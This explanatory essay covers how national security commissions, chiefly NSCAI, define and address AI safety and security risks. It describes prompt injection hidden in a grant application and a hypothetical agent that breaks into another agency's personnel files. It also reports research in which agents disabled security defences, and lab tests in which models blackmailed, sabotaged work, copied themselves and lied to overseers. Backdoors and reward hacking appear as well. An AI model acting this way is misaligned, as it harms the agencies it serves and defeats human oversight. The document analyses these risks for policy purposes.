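# How national security commissions treat the safety and security risks of advanced AI

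## What the commissions are, and what "safety" and "security" mean

A national security commission is a group of people whom a government appoints to study a threat and recommend what to do about it. Congress set up the first US commission on AI, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), in 2018. Since then, various commissions, committees, task forces and hired consultants have advised governments on the risks of advanced AI. Their reports deal with both safety and security. AI safety concerns systems that malfunction or pursue something their makers did not intend, which can happen without an enemy. AI security concerns people who steal, corrupt or attack AI systems, or who use AI to do harm. Officials use the two words inconsistently, which makes their documents harder to compare.

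### Who appoints a commission, and what it may ask

US law does not define "congressional commission". The Congressional Research Service, in *Congressional Commissions* (2026), counts a body as one if Congress created it, it is temporary, its role is to advise or commemorate, members of Congress choose at least some of its members, and it reports to Congress. By this definition, Congress created 174 commissions between 1989 and 2025, including the inquiry into the attacks of September 11, 2001 and a panel to celebrate the centenary of Route 66.

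The statute that creates a commission sets its mandate, the number of seats and who fills them, its powers, funding, reporting deadline and closing date. Leaders of both parties in the House and Senate usually appoint the members or recommend candidates to whoever does. Some commissions have had less than six months to report, while others have had three years or more.

What a commission writes depends a good deal on the wording of its mandate. In 2018 Congress created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission to find a strategy against cyberattacks, and named some strategies for it to weigh, including deterrence, constant engagement with hostile hackers, and international norms. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 116-458* records that the commission recommended a combination of all three. NSCAI's mandate was to advance AI for the country's security and defence needs, and anything its members wanted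 to write about accidents had to fit within that mandate.

Most commissioners are experts, former officials or executives, and some commissions also include serving legislators. NSCAI had fifteen members, including its chairman, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and its vice chair, Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense. Others came from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google. The members knew the technology, and several worked for companies that sell it to the government. The Congressional Research Service lists members' agendas and biases among the long-standing complaints about commissions.

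### From advice to law

A commission has no power to carry out its recommendations, and Congress need not act on its report or even reply to it. Some critics suspect that legislators like this arrangement because they can take credit for raising a hard subject while leaving someone else to risk taking a position. Congress can choose to limit its own discretion. Five times it empowered commissions to list military bases to close or reorganise, and it considered the lists under special "fast track" rules so that members could not fight over each base. No AI commission's recommendations have been covered by such rules.

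The usual route into law for a commission's recommendations is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence bill that Congress passes every year. The act for fiscal 2019 also created NSCAI and the Solarium Commission. The NDAA sets policy and authorises spending, but separate appropriations laws provide the money, as the Congressional Research Service's *FY2021 National Defense Authorization Act* explains. A recommendation that needs funds therefore requires a second vote in Congress.

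The Solarium Commission used this route better than any other body discussed here. The trade magazine FCW (2020) reported that the commission wrote many of its reforms as draft law and that the legislators among its members introduced dozens of amendments to the defence bill. The Washington think tank FDD (2020) counted 25 of the commission's 52 legislative recommendations in the final text. The act established a National Cyber Director, which the commission celebrated as a step towards dominance in cyberspace.

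NSCAI's former spokesperson told the newsletter The Batch that the commission got 19 recommendations into the same act (*U.S. AI Strategy In Gear*). The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, or NSCEB (2026), counted 26 provisions in law by August 2026 that reflect its advice, some only in part. Most of these tallies come from commissions and their former staff, and a test of recruits' computational thinking counts as much in them as a new White House office. The tallies are decent evidence that a commission had supporters in Congress, but they don't do much to show that it changed policy.

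### Four kinds of body

NSCAI, the Solarium Commission and NSCEB are all temporary congressional commissions. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) is a standing commission, meaning it has no closing date. It reports to Congress every year, so it can repeat a recommendation that Congress ignored the year before. It is not on the Congressional Research Service's list, which covers only temporary bodies.

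An executive task force answers to the president or to an agency head, who may be the only reader of its report. One example is the Super Intelligence Force, the White House group that was preparing a report on AI risk in December 2026 under the Director of National Intelligence. An agency can also buy a report from a contractor, as the State Department did from Gladstone AI, a small firm whose 2024 study warned of an "extinction-level" threat. Such a report can be blunter than a committee's because no bipartisan panel has to sign it, but for the same reason nobody in government has to endorse it.

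An advisory body's name doesn't reliably show what kind it is. Some congressional commissions are called a "board" or "task force", and Congress has also created committees that advise the president.

### Whether the harm needs an adversary

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines AI safety as dealing with unintended harm and AI security as dealing with intentional attack. This roughly matches ordinary usage, in which aviation safety deals with faulty engines and airport security with people who might attack, an example adapted from *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy.

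In their example, Alice sends Bob a message *m* over a noisy line. To catch accidental errors, she attaches a checksum, *S* = CRC(*m*), a short number computed from the message by a public formula. Bob recomputes it from the message he receives, and a mismatch reveals an error. The checksum doesn't protect against Eve, who alters the message on purpose and can compute a new checksum to match. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a message authentication code, *S* = MAC(*m*, *k*), which depends on a secret key *k* that Eve does not have. Noise and Eve can both change the message, but only Eve can adapt to the defence, so a defence built for noise fails against her.

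Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, instead distinguishes the two by the direction of harm, a test he takes from the safety researchers Bloomfield and Rushby. Harm by the system to its surroundings is a safety problem, and harm to the system from something in its surroundings is a security problem. This test usually gives the same answer as the earlier one, but they differ on deliberate misuse and on AI agents that go wrong by themselves.

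Suppose a federal department uses an AI agent, a program built on a language model that can open files and run commands without supervision, to compile a monthly report on grants. The agent breaks into another agency's personnel database and copies 40,000 records. The break-in could have any of four causes. The table matches each cause to the agencies whose current duties come closest to covering it.

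| Cause | Adversary? | Safety or security | Who would take it up | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker hijacked the agent | Yes, an outsider | Security | The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency; the FBI | Screen what the agent reads; restrict its access; pursue the attacker |
| A user ordered the break-in | Yes, the user | Security (misuse) | The FBI and prosecutors; the department's insider-threat office if the user is on staff | Account controls; a model that refuses; prosecution |
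| The agent read a vague instruction too broadly | No | Safety | The department and its AI supplier, with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation for testing | Narrower permissions; clearer instructions; tests before use |
| The agent pursued a goal nobody intended | No | Safety, though it resembles an insider threat | No clear owner | Adversarial tests; constant monitoring; limits that hold even if the agent works against them |

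During the incident, nobody would know which row applied. The first responders would be network defenders looking for an intruder, so they would treat even an accident as a security case until somebody thought to ask what the agent had been trying to do.

An attacker could hijack the agent simply by hiding a sentence in a grant application that instructs it to fetch the personnel files. This is prompt injection, which works because language models do not reliably distinguish the text they process from the instructions they follow. Lin and colleagues class it as an attack, and therefore as a security problem, but add that an overly trusting model is easier to attack. In this example, the model's excessive trust is a safety flaw that leads to a security breach.

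The two tests classify the user's order differently. It is a security problem by the adversary test, but a safety problem by Zhao's, because the harm runs outward from a system that nobody has tampered with. Published usage is also divided. Lin and colleagues put deliberate misuse under security and note that the *International AI Safety Report*, the scientific assessment that Yoshua Bengio leads, puts malicious use under safety. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) collects rival definitions of the field, some confined to "unintended behavior" and others broad enough to include misuse. The definition by adversary is more useful for assigning work, because an investigator can look for a culprit, but it does not determine the remedy. Training a model to refuse such orders is ordinary alignment work, which aims to make a system's behaviour match what its developers and users intend.

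Suppose a manager gives an agent a vague instruction, such as "get whatever figures you need", and some of the figures are behind a login. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes research in which agents on harmless tasks met an obstacle and then exploited vulnerabilities, disabled security defences and found ways around software that blocks data from leaving a network. In such a case the agent is pursuing the user's goal by unwelcome means, so tighter permissions would help a lot, but an agent with a goal of its own may look for ways around the permissions too.

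### The insider that is not a person

Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, argue that US agencies should treat this last kind of agent as they treat a cleared employee who might do harm. They work at Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and at the AI Policy Network. In their account, insider risk has two elements: the insider has authorised access, and the insider does something that can damage national security. Malice is not required. The National Insider Threat Task Force's definition covers harm done "wittingly or unwittingly", so the agent's conduct in the example fits it, but the agent itself does not, because most of the rules refer to "a person" or to "personnel". The programmes that vet and monitor government staff may therefore not cover software at all.

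The part of this argument about access is solid. Pistillo and colleagues cite AI models on the Pentagon's classified networks and more than 1.3 million users of GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI service. The part about behaviour rests mainly on laboratory tests, in which models have resorted to blackmail, sabotaged work, tried to copy themselves and lied to their overseers. Pistillo and colleagues concede that such tests do not show how a model will act once deployed, but also point to occasional incidents outside the laboratory.

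Their description of agents as "functionally indistinguishable" from human insiders goes too far. The threat of prison deters employees but has no obvious effect on an agent, and one agent can run as thousands of copies. *AI Security Priorities* describes the difficulty better. Security frameworks expect either many users with few privileges or a few trusted users, but agents can be both numerous and trusted.

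*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls the same case an "agentic insider threat" and contends that lists of threats sorted by type of attack misclassify it, because it has no attacker. The survey also claims that no test before deployment can detect such an agent. That follows only because the survey defines the agent as one that behaves well in every test, whereas a real one might misbehave during testing. Pistillo and colleagues ask for tests as well as monitoring after deployment, which seems sensible as long as nobody knows how well misaligned agents can hide.

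Two other cases involve both safety and security. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. If a foreign intelligence service steals the weights, that is a security failure, but the thief can then strip out the model's refusals and undo the developer's safety work. If a model copies its own weights to an outside server, the developer loses control of them just as it would in a theft, even though nobody stole them.

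The other case is a hidden backdoor. An attacker slips poisoned examples into the training data, and the model behaves normally until it meets a particular phrase or date. If the agent in the example had a backdoor, the break-in would be the work of an adversary who may have poisoned the data years earlier. Like a misaligned agent, though, it would behave well in every test and badly later. Learning to detect one problem would bring researchers much closer to detecting the other, so safety researchers and security agencies have a practical reason to share tools even where they disagree about terminology.

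### One word in Chinese

Chinese has a single common word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security", so translators have to choose between them, and their choices differ. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated a draft national standard as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), although the Chinese draft's own English title used "security". In a note, the translator explains that the text deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems, and less with deliberate abuse or sabotage. For an earlier document, CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper 2019 Edition* (2019), the translator judged "security" the better fit.

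Neither "safety" nor "security" describes the draft standard well. According to CSET's summary, it is mostly about stopping AI systems from producing content that the Communist Party objects to, and the first risk it lists is incitement to subvert state power. "AI safety" in a translated Chinese document may therefore not mean what a researcher in London or San Francisco means by it. *Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper" (Excerpts)*, a translation by Stanford's DigiChina project, lists the technology's immaturity and its malicious use under one heading.

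Zhao, who teaches cybersecurity at Wuhan University, thinks using *anquan* for both safety and security causes problems inside China too. His example is a self-driving car whose makers claim to have covered every identified hazard. An attacker gets past the signature check on software updates and installs one that changes how the car perceives the road. If the review documents call everything an *anquan* problem, reviewers may ask only whether the hazard analysis was complete, and never ask for evidence about the signature check. Chinese engineers know the difference, he writes, but lack an easy way to express it in a title or a form. He proposes using *anbao*, a word already used for guarding people and premises, to mean security, while leaving the names of existing laws and standards unchanged.

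### A broad official definition

The US National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC) chose to make "safety" cover nearly everything. Congress created it through the defence act for fiscal 2021 to advise the president. Its members came from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, from universities, and from labour and civil society groups. None came from a defence or intelligence agency, although the committee heard from experts including Chris Inglis, the first National Cyber Director, in March 2024.

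Two months later, NAIAC's *Findings & Recommendations* (2024) concluded that "AI safety is expansive". It included technical errors, biased decisions, phishing by criminals who use language models, and the possible use of AI in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks as safety concerns. It also included the organisations around an AI system, citing the 1907 collapse of the Quebec Bridge and the Chernobyl accident as failures of people and bureaucracy as much as of engineering. The committee urged the US AI Safety Institute, then a few months old, to take the same broad view.

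Under this definition, at least three of the four break-ins are safety problems, and the hijacking probably is too, since the committee counts technical vulnerabilities and exploits. The definition therefore can't help the department decide whether to call the FBI. Unlike the other definitions, though, it covers the fact that somebody in the department gave a report-writing agent enough access to reach another agency's files, and that nobody was watching it at night. The inquiry should examine the decision to grant that access, whatever the cause of the break-in.

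NAIAC was more sceptical of the risks that most worry alignment researchers. It described alignment as intuitively sensible but hard to measure, and called the evidence for catastrophic risk "for now, largely speculative". By June 2026, Pistillo and colleagues could cite several experiments in which models had deceived or sabotaged the people overseeing them. The behaviour itself is therefore no longer speculative, though lying in a test is still far from causing a catastrophe.

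## 2018 to 2020: the first US commission on AI, and what safety researchers asked of it

NSCAI started as a bill from Elise Stefanik, a Republican congresswoman from New York. According to the trade site ExecutiveGov, she wanted the United States to become "the global leader" in AI for the sake of its security and economy. Congress created the commission in section 1051 of the defence act for fiscal 2019, which President Trump signed on August 13, 2018. The act allowed six months for a first report, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2018). That deadline passed before the commission started work in March 2019.

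### The mandate and the members

Section 1051 gave the commissioners the general aim of advancing AI for national security and a list of subjects to examine. The preface to NSCAI's *Final Report* (2021) summarises the list in order: national competitiveness, keeping a technological advantage, international trends, investment in research, workforce and training, the potential risks of military use, ethical concerns, data standards and data sharing, and the future evolution of AI. The potential risks of military use come sixth, after five subjects that are mostly about gaining or keeping a lead.

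The item on risk was broader than that summary suggests. C4ISRNET's *Googlers headline new commission on AI and national security* described it as covering military uses of AI by the United States "or others", so Congress did ask about the hazards of America's own systems. The last item on the list asked for "appropriate mechanisms for managing such technology", which is vague enough to cover almost any safety concern. The act defined AI in five ways, one of which covers systems "designed to think or act like a human". The commissioners could therefore have studied artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform all the intellectual tasks a person can, but they chose not to.

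The four members from large technology companies were Safra Catz, who ran Oracle; Andrew Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business; Andrew Moore of Google; and Eric Horvitz, a senior scientist at Microsoft. Another four came from research institutions: Steve Chien from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, José-Marie Griffiths from Dakota State University, William Mark from SRI International and Kenneth Ford from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition. Gilman Louie was a venture capitalist. Besides Work, the former officials included Katharina McFarland, who had overseen Pentagon purchasing, and Mignon Clyburn, a former telecommunications regulator. Jason Matheny had directed IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, before leading CSET at Georgetown.

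Inside Defense reported that Senator Mark Warner of Virginia nominated a fellow senator, Martin Heinrich, for the last seat on NSCAI, then withdrew the nomination and appointed Chris Darby. Darby was the head of In-Q-Tel, which invests in start-ups for the intelligence agencies. NSCAI therefore had no member who could introduce its proposals as amendments, the way legislators on the Solarium Commission did. It also had no member from an organisation devoted to AI safety.

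### Danzig's case against relying on superiority

Eleven weeks before the act became law, *Technology Roulette* (2018) set out a safety argument addressed to the defence establishment. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, wrote it for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

Danzig accepted that the US military had good reasons to seek technological superiority, above all to deter attacks. But deterrence only influences decisions to attack, so it doesn't prevent accidents. Rivals also soon copy new technology, and some of them have lower safety standards and smaller safety budgets. As more militaries acquire complex systems, those systems can interact in more unforeseen ways. Danzig therefore expected progress towards superiority to increase the risk of losing control, and predicted that the American security establishment would, on a number of occasions,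 "lose control of what it creates".

He meant more by loss of control than alignment researchers usually do. He included accidents, unforeseen effects and sabotage, and was writing about synthetic biology as well as AI. His argument doesn't depend on machines having goals of their own, which probably made it easier for a military audience to take seriously.

Pentagon officials usually answered such worries by promising to keep a "human in the loop" to make the final decision to use lethal force. Danzig thought this safeguard had "little and declining benefit". Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* (2018), based partly on an interview with him, explains that an officer who approves a strike often sees only what sensors and software put on a screen. If the software has labelled construction workers with pipes as insurgents with rocket launchers, the officer has only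 the machine's own evidence to check that label against.

The article also describes two accidents from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A Patriot missile battery's computer mistook a British jet for an enemy target, the battery's crew did not overrule it in time, and both airmen in the jet died. The Army then took its Patriots off automatic mode, but one unit misunderstood an order and switched it back on, and a US Navy pilot was killed. The second accident supports Danzig's argument better than the first because it happened after the Army had tried to fix the problem.

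He proposed that the military plan for accidents as seriously as it plans for attacks, and that engineers build in ways to limit failures before anybody depends on a system. He also wanted the United States to work with its opponents on reporting systems, shared controls, contingency plans and treaties. His report reproduced a checklist that Matheny used at IARPA before starting a research programme. Its questions included how quickly a rival or a terrorist group could turn the technology into a weapon, whether the United States would regret having developed it if it leaked, and whether defences could be developed first.

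The weak point in Danzig's argument is that nobody can reliably estimate these risks, as he conceded. The argument therefore can't show how much superiority would be worth giving up for safety, and a general who expects China to pull ahead could agree with all of it and still hurry.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker from outside the defence world that funds work on catastrophic risks, paid for the report with a grant in August 2017. It later recommended another $400,352 so that Danzig could take the report's ideas to officials. He did get a hearing at the launch, where CNAS seated him with a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and with managers from IARPA and its military counterpart, DARPA.

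### The interim report and its "ethical imperative"

NSCAI's *Interim Report* (2019) cites Danzig on accidents and on diplomacy. The commissioners saw threats both from adversaries using AI and from any AI system used "without safeguards", whoever owned it. They then described eight threats, including cyberattacks, disinformation and the loss of US military advantage, and put accidents last. On accidents, they warned that AI is brittle outside test conditions, that people may rely on it too much, and that several AI systems could interact with catastrophic results.

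Danzig had predicted that the United States would lose control of its own creations. The commissioners softened this in their passage on accidents, where they blamed "some nations or actors" who may lower their standards. Elsewhere they warned against rushing any AI application into use without enough testing, but their examples of recklessness were Chinese and Russian.

The commission discussed AGI in one paragraph. It wrote that the arrival date of AGI was widely debated and that machines were still far worse than people at learning broadly and using common sense, so it would concentrate on "narrow" AI, which performs particular tasks. It cited Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) only on the limits of existing machines, though the book is best known for arguing that a machine much cleverer than people might be impossible to control.

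The commissioners expressed their view of safety most clearly when they claimed that the country had an "ethical imperative" to bring safe, reliable and secure AI into use faster. These systems had to be shown to protect Americans, reduce the dangers to troops and make warfare more discriminating, which could spare civilians. The commissioners argued that inaction raises as many ethical problems as deployment does.

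Few people would disagree, given all those conditions. But it is hard to know whether a system is safe before using it, and here the commissioners leaned towards speed. They acknowledged a tension between fielding AI quickly and making sure it works safely, but added that "technical hurdles" must not become "excuses for inaction". They also saw some benefit in early use, because feedback from users improves testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), the checks that a system meets its specification and serves its purpose.

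The commissioners had reason to be impatient. One program that took two weeks to write needed more than six months of approvals to share data, another six months to a year for permission to run on an existing network, and several more months for updates. They found that policy and procedure, rather than technical barriers, caused almost all such delays. Cutting that paperwork needn't make anyone less safe. But if a system's designers can't yet explain why it fails, the technical hurdle is a safety problem, and the wording about excuses doesn't distinguish that kind of hurdle from paperwork.

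The commissioners followed Danzig more closely on diplomacy. They suggested that American and Chinese researchers discuss AI safety, starting with uses that pose "unacceptable risks of escalation or loss of control". They were also considering an agreement with China and Russia that no AI system may authorise a nuclear launch. They doubted that anyone could verify it, but thought a shared norm might still be worth having.

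### What NSCAI meant by "aligning"

NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020), sent in March, referred to efforts to "win the AI competition" and put ethical and responsible AI last of six areas. NSCAI's *Key Considerations for Responsible Development & Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) covered that area much more fully in July. It recommended practices to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, the FBI and other departments for both the systems they buy and those they build. The commissioners called it a paradigm for "aligning" the development and behaviour of AI systems with goals and values.

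They used the word in two senses. The first was legal and political, meaning that an AI system should respect privacy, fair treatment, human rights and the law of armed conflict. Software that helps decide which service members to promote, for example, might learn and repeat old biases. The second, technical sense concerned the values that engineers build into a system, sometimes without noticing.

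Ordinary engineering choices reflect some of those values. Suppose a program scans video of 1,000 people carrying long objects, of whom 20 have rocket launchers and 980 have pipes. It gives each person a score between 0 and 1 and flags everyone above a threshold. The invented figures below show how the results might differ between two thresholds. Precision is the share of flagged people who have launchers, and recall is the share of launchers the program finds.

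| Threshold | Launchers flagged | Pipes flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19 of 20 | 61 of 980 | 24% | 95% |
| 0.9 | 12 of 20 | 3 of 980 | 80% | 60% |

The lower threshold endangers more workers and the higher one endangers more soldiers. A more accurate program would ease this conflict, but as long as it makes mistakes, somebody has to choose between the two thresholds. NSCAI asked agencies to record how they had made such choices.

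Values also enter through a utility function, a formula that scores possible outcomes so that a system can choose the best. With several objectives, a simple version is

U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x)

where each *u* measures how well outcome *x* serves one objective and each *w* is the weight that the designers give it. Anything the designers forget has, in effect, a weight of zero, so the system may sacrifice any amount of it for a tiny gain elsewhere. NSCAI compared the result to the fable of the Sorcerer's Apprentice, in which an enchanted broom fetches water until the house floods. One of its remedies was to set limits on "disallowed outcomes", which no gain on the other objectives can outweigh.

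The commissioners also distinguished intentional failures, which attackers cause, from unintentional ones. Lin and colleagues later drew a similar distinction between security and safety. The commissioners' first example of an unintentional failure was reward hacking, in which a system scores well under the rules as written but defeats their purpose. They wanted "red teams", groups that try to make a system fail, to look for both kinds of failure.

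All this overlaps with a central concern of alignment research, that people find it hard to write down what they want. There is less overlap on remedies. NSCAI advised testing a system under a thorough list of realistic conditions to find unintentional failures. That makes sense for a system that behaves the same way in a test as in use, but it would not catch an agent that hides its behaviour from testers. The two senses of "aligning" can also conflict, since a surveillance system that does exactly what an authoritarian government wants is aligned in the technical sense but violates every value in the commission's first section.

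### The joint submission of September 2020

NSCAI invited public comments in May 2020. The next month, in a lawsuit brought by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a federal court ruled that the commission had to hold open meetings and provide its records. Its staff had already consulted a wide range of organisations, including OpenAI, the weapons maker Raytheon and Human Rights Watch, which campaigns against "killer robots".

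Three organisations that study the dangers of advanced AI answered the invitation together on September 30 with a fifteen-page submission, *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* (2020). The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute is a think tank concerned with the gravest threats to humanity. The Future of Life Institute supports research and campaigns on the risks of new technologies. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), at the University of California, Berkeley, does technical research on making AI "provably beneficial".

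The three organisations began by asking for a broader view of national security. They argued that competition between great powers could not be the only concern when COVID-19 had already killed more than 200,000 Americans and the Pentagon expected recurrent flooding at 60 of the 79 military sites it had examined. They wanted more money for AI research on pandemics and climate change, new National Security Council staff to coordinate AI policy, and an executive order on autonomous weapons. The dangers they list are sensible, but much of this part concerns what AI could do about other threats, and it takes up pages they could have spent on the dangers of AI itself.

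They then quoted the "ethical imperative" back to the commission, and worried that political and military incentives "could favor expediency over safety". They cited Danzig and a formal model of an AI race in which developers skimp on safety to win. To change the incentives, they recommended that the Pentagon reward people who find faults and hold to account those who undermine trustworthy use. They also wanted it to write national and international AI safety standards into its procurement rules, so contractors would have to meet them to make a sale.

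They disagreed with NSCAI most sharply over testing. They wanted strict testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), with faster review only in "highly specific and atypical circumstances", and periodic checks by an outside body such as the Government Accountability Office. They also wanted the tests to cover tail risks, meaning very unlikely but disastrous failures, such as an accidental escalation of a war.

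Ordinary trials are bad at finding rare, disastrous failures. If a system fails with probability *p* on each use, independently of other uses, its chance of passing *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A system that fails once in 10,000 uses would pass 1,000 trials about 90% of the time. If an army then used it 100,000 times, it should expect about ten failures. Early use would reveal such a fault, as NSCAI hoped, but only by letting the disaster happen. The three organisations therefore had the better argument about failures of this kind, although early use is a reasonable way to improve low-stakes software, such as a program that sorts invoices.

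The three organisations wanted the National Science Foundation to make safety and ethics well-funded parts of its new AI institutes. They also backed a proposal from the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, for a university research programme on AI safety, security and robustness. NSCAI had suggested that the government start with "track 1.5" or "track 2" dialogues, in which outside experts talk with or without officials present. The organisations went further and asked for track 1 talks, between governments, as well as track 1.5, and wanted the talks to include rivals. They pointed to the Pugwash conferences, at which scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons.

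AGI appears in only one sentence, in a recommendation about how intelligence agencies forecast world affairs. That sentence calls for particular attention to AGI's possible arrival "in coming years or decades" because of its "tremendous risk and uncertainty". The footnote cites an essay by Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, but no technical research.

### Why the submission hardly mentioned alignment

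The submission also mentions misaligned goals only once, in a paragraph about power stations, electrical grids and nuclear command systems. It lists "misalignment between AI objective functions and human goals" as one possible cause of failure, alongside malfunctions and unexpected interactions. None of its sixteen recommendations is specifically about alignment, which is surprising from a group that included CHAI, whose main subject is alignment.

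The three organisations did not explain the choice, but their text gives some clues. To persuade this particular commission, they repeatedly quoted its earlier reports and used section 1051's wording on "appropriate mechanisms" to argue for rules that the government would update regularly. NSCAI had already said that it would concentrate on narrow AI, so it could have dismissed a long argument about AGI as outside its work. The organisations also said they wanted to show a consensus, and with their different priorities they could agree more easily on testing and diplomacy than on a theory of how advanced AI might go wrong.

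The evidence available in 2020 may also have shaped what researchers asked for. They could point to game-playing programs that scored points in ways their designers never intended, but they had little to show an official who asked whether an AI system would deceive its operators. Strict tests, outside review and talks with rivals would help if misaligned systems appeared later, but they were also useful against ordinary accidents, so an official could support them without taking a view on AGI.

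It was probably good tactics, but it missed an opportunity. Two months earlier, in *Key Considerations*, NSCAI had discussed reward hacking and badly specified objectives in more detail than the safety organisations now did. The organisations had read the July recommendations that *Key Considerations* came from, since they quoted them on the danger of combining AI systems. The commissioners had already accepted that objectives could be badly specified, but the organisations did not ask them in the submission what would happen when a system with such an objective became capable enough to resist correction.

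## 2021: what the NSCAI final report said about safety, security and general AI

NSCAI's members unanimously approved their final report and submitted it to Congress and the president on March 1, 2021, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). The report was more than 750 pages long, which gave the commissioners room to cover safety in more depth than in 2019, but their public message was mostly about urgency. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work wrote that Americans had "not yet grappled" with how profoundly AI would affect their economy, security and welfare.

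### Where safety falls in the plan

NSCAI's *The Final Report* has two parts of eight chapters each. Part I, "Defending America in the AI Era", covers AI-enabled threats, the digital foundations of defence, warfare, autonomous weapons, intelligence, technical staff, confidence in AI systems, and civil liberties. Part II, "Winning the Technology Competition", covers national strategy, competition for talent, research funding, intellectual property, microchips, technology protection, alliances, and related fields such as biotechnology.

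The report discusses safety mainly in chapters 4 and 7, both in Part I, which covers the government's own use of AI. In Part II, the commissioners asked the government to help companies and universities develop AI faster, but they devoted no chapter to making those systems safe. They treated safety as a problem more for agencies that use AI than for the companies that build the most capable models. An agency can refuse to buy an unsafe model, but the developer can still sell it to other customers.

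The report spreads its discussion of security across more chapters. Chapter 1 covers people who use AI for cyberattacks, disinformation and harvesting personal data to manipulate or coerce individuals. Chapter 7 mentions attacks on AI systems, and chapter 14 is about theft and unwanted transfer of technology. NSCAI asked for a round-the-clock operations centre against disinformation, cybersecurity support for research institutions, stricter visa vetting, and export controls on the machines that make advanced chips. The commissioners knew that export controls are poor at stopping the spread of algorithms, which anyone can copy, and this is probably why they concentrated on hardware.

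The commissioners wanted non-defence spending on AI research to double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, which implies about $2 billion in 2022. They called a $40 billion investment a "modest down payment for future breakthroughs", as quoted in VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*. The executive summary's paragraph on making AI reliable calls for research investments but gives no amount.

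### What "justified confidence" means

The commissioners' criterion for fielding AI was "justified confidence". They took the term from ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-1, an international standard for systems and software engineering, according to a note in the report's seventh chapter, *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*. That standard defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence". People need those grounds before they depend on a system, and they need stronger grounds the more they depend on it.

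Confidence alone is a feeling, and an operator may have plenty of it in a bad system. To justify it, somebody has to produce evidence and explain why the evidence supports relying on this system for this purpose. Tests are one source of such evidence. Suppose a system completes *n* independent trials without a failure. The highest failure rate *p* that is still plausible, at the usual 95% level, solves

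(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a system completes 300 trials without a failure, an agency can be fairly confident that it fails less than 1% of the time. That may be enough for a program that sorts mail, but for one that warns of incoming missiles, the agency might want a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. Showing that would take about 30,000 trials without a failure, or some other kind of evidence.

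NSCAI proposed no such thresholds. It told agencies to answer the question "how much confidence in the machine is enough confidence?" for each circumstance. This is sensible, since no single threshold could suit both mail and missile systems, but an agency in a hurry can settle for less confidence to meet its schedule.

The commissioners' main argument for the standard was that AI would otherwise fail to spread. If systems often malfunction, they wrote, leaders won't adopt them, operators won't use them and Congress won't pay for them. NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (January 2021) had argued the same way. It borrowed a motto from basketball coach John Wooden, "be quick, but don't hurry", and warned that hurrying would be dangerous if it made Americans lose confidence in AI's benefits. It added that delay would leave the next generation with outdated tools against a modern enemy.

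This was a shrewd way to interest generals in testing, but it works best for failures that people notice. Users keep trusting a system with a rare or hidden fault until the fault does damage, and an agency that mainly wants its staff to adopt AI has little reason to look for it. The commissioners gave a second reason in their passage on accountability, writing that Congress and the public need to see that the government can fix critical flaws in time to prevent "inadvertent disasters".

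### The five areas of chapter 7

The chapter first covers whether AI is robust and reliable. It starts with ordinary errors, in which a classifier raises a false alarm or misses something real, and then lists three further weaknesses. AI systems are brittle, meaning they may fail suddenly when conditions differ from those they can handle, and it is hard to predict where that will happen. They are also open to attack and can show unwanted bias in use. A note adds that people and ordinary software have limits too, but that scientists know less about why, when and how AI fails.

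NSCAI recommended more federal research on security, robustness and interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its output. It also called for risk assessments by experts from several disciplines, better documentation, and system designs that limit the damage when a component fails. In a hypothetical program that looks for tanks in drone footage, one check could reject blurred images before the program processes them, and another could reject any "tank" that appears to be moving at 300 kilometres an hour. A separate monitor would check for unusual patterns of error, and testers would subject the whole system to "aggressive stress testing". None of the advice under this heading deals specifically with bias, though the report has a separate chapter on civil rights.

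The next area is how people and AI work together. People trust machines too much in some situations and too little in others. Designers have to give an operator enough information without overwhelming them, and make clear when the machine should hand over control. The Patriot crews in Iraq faced similar problems in 2003. NSCAI recommended a long-term research programme at the national security laboratories, experiments with the people who will use the systems, clearer policies on human roles, and continuing training.

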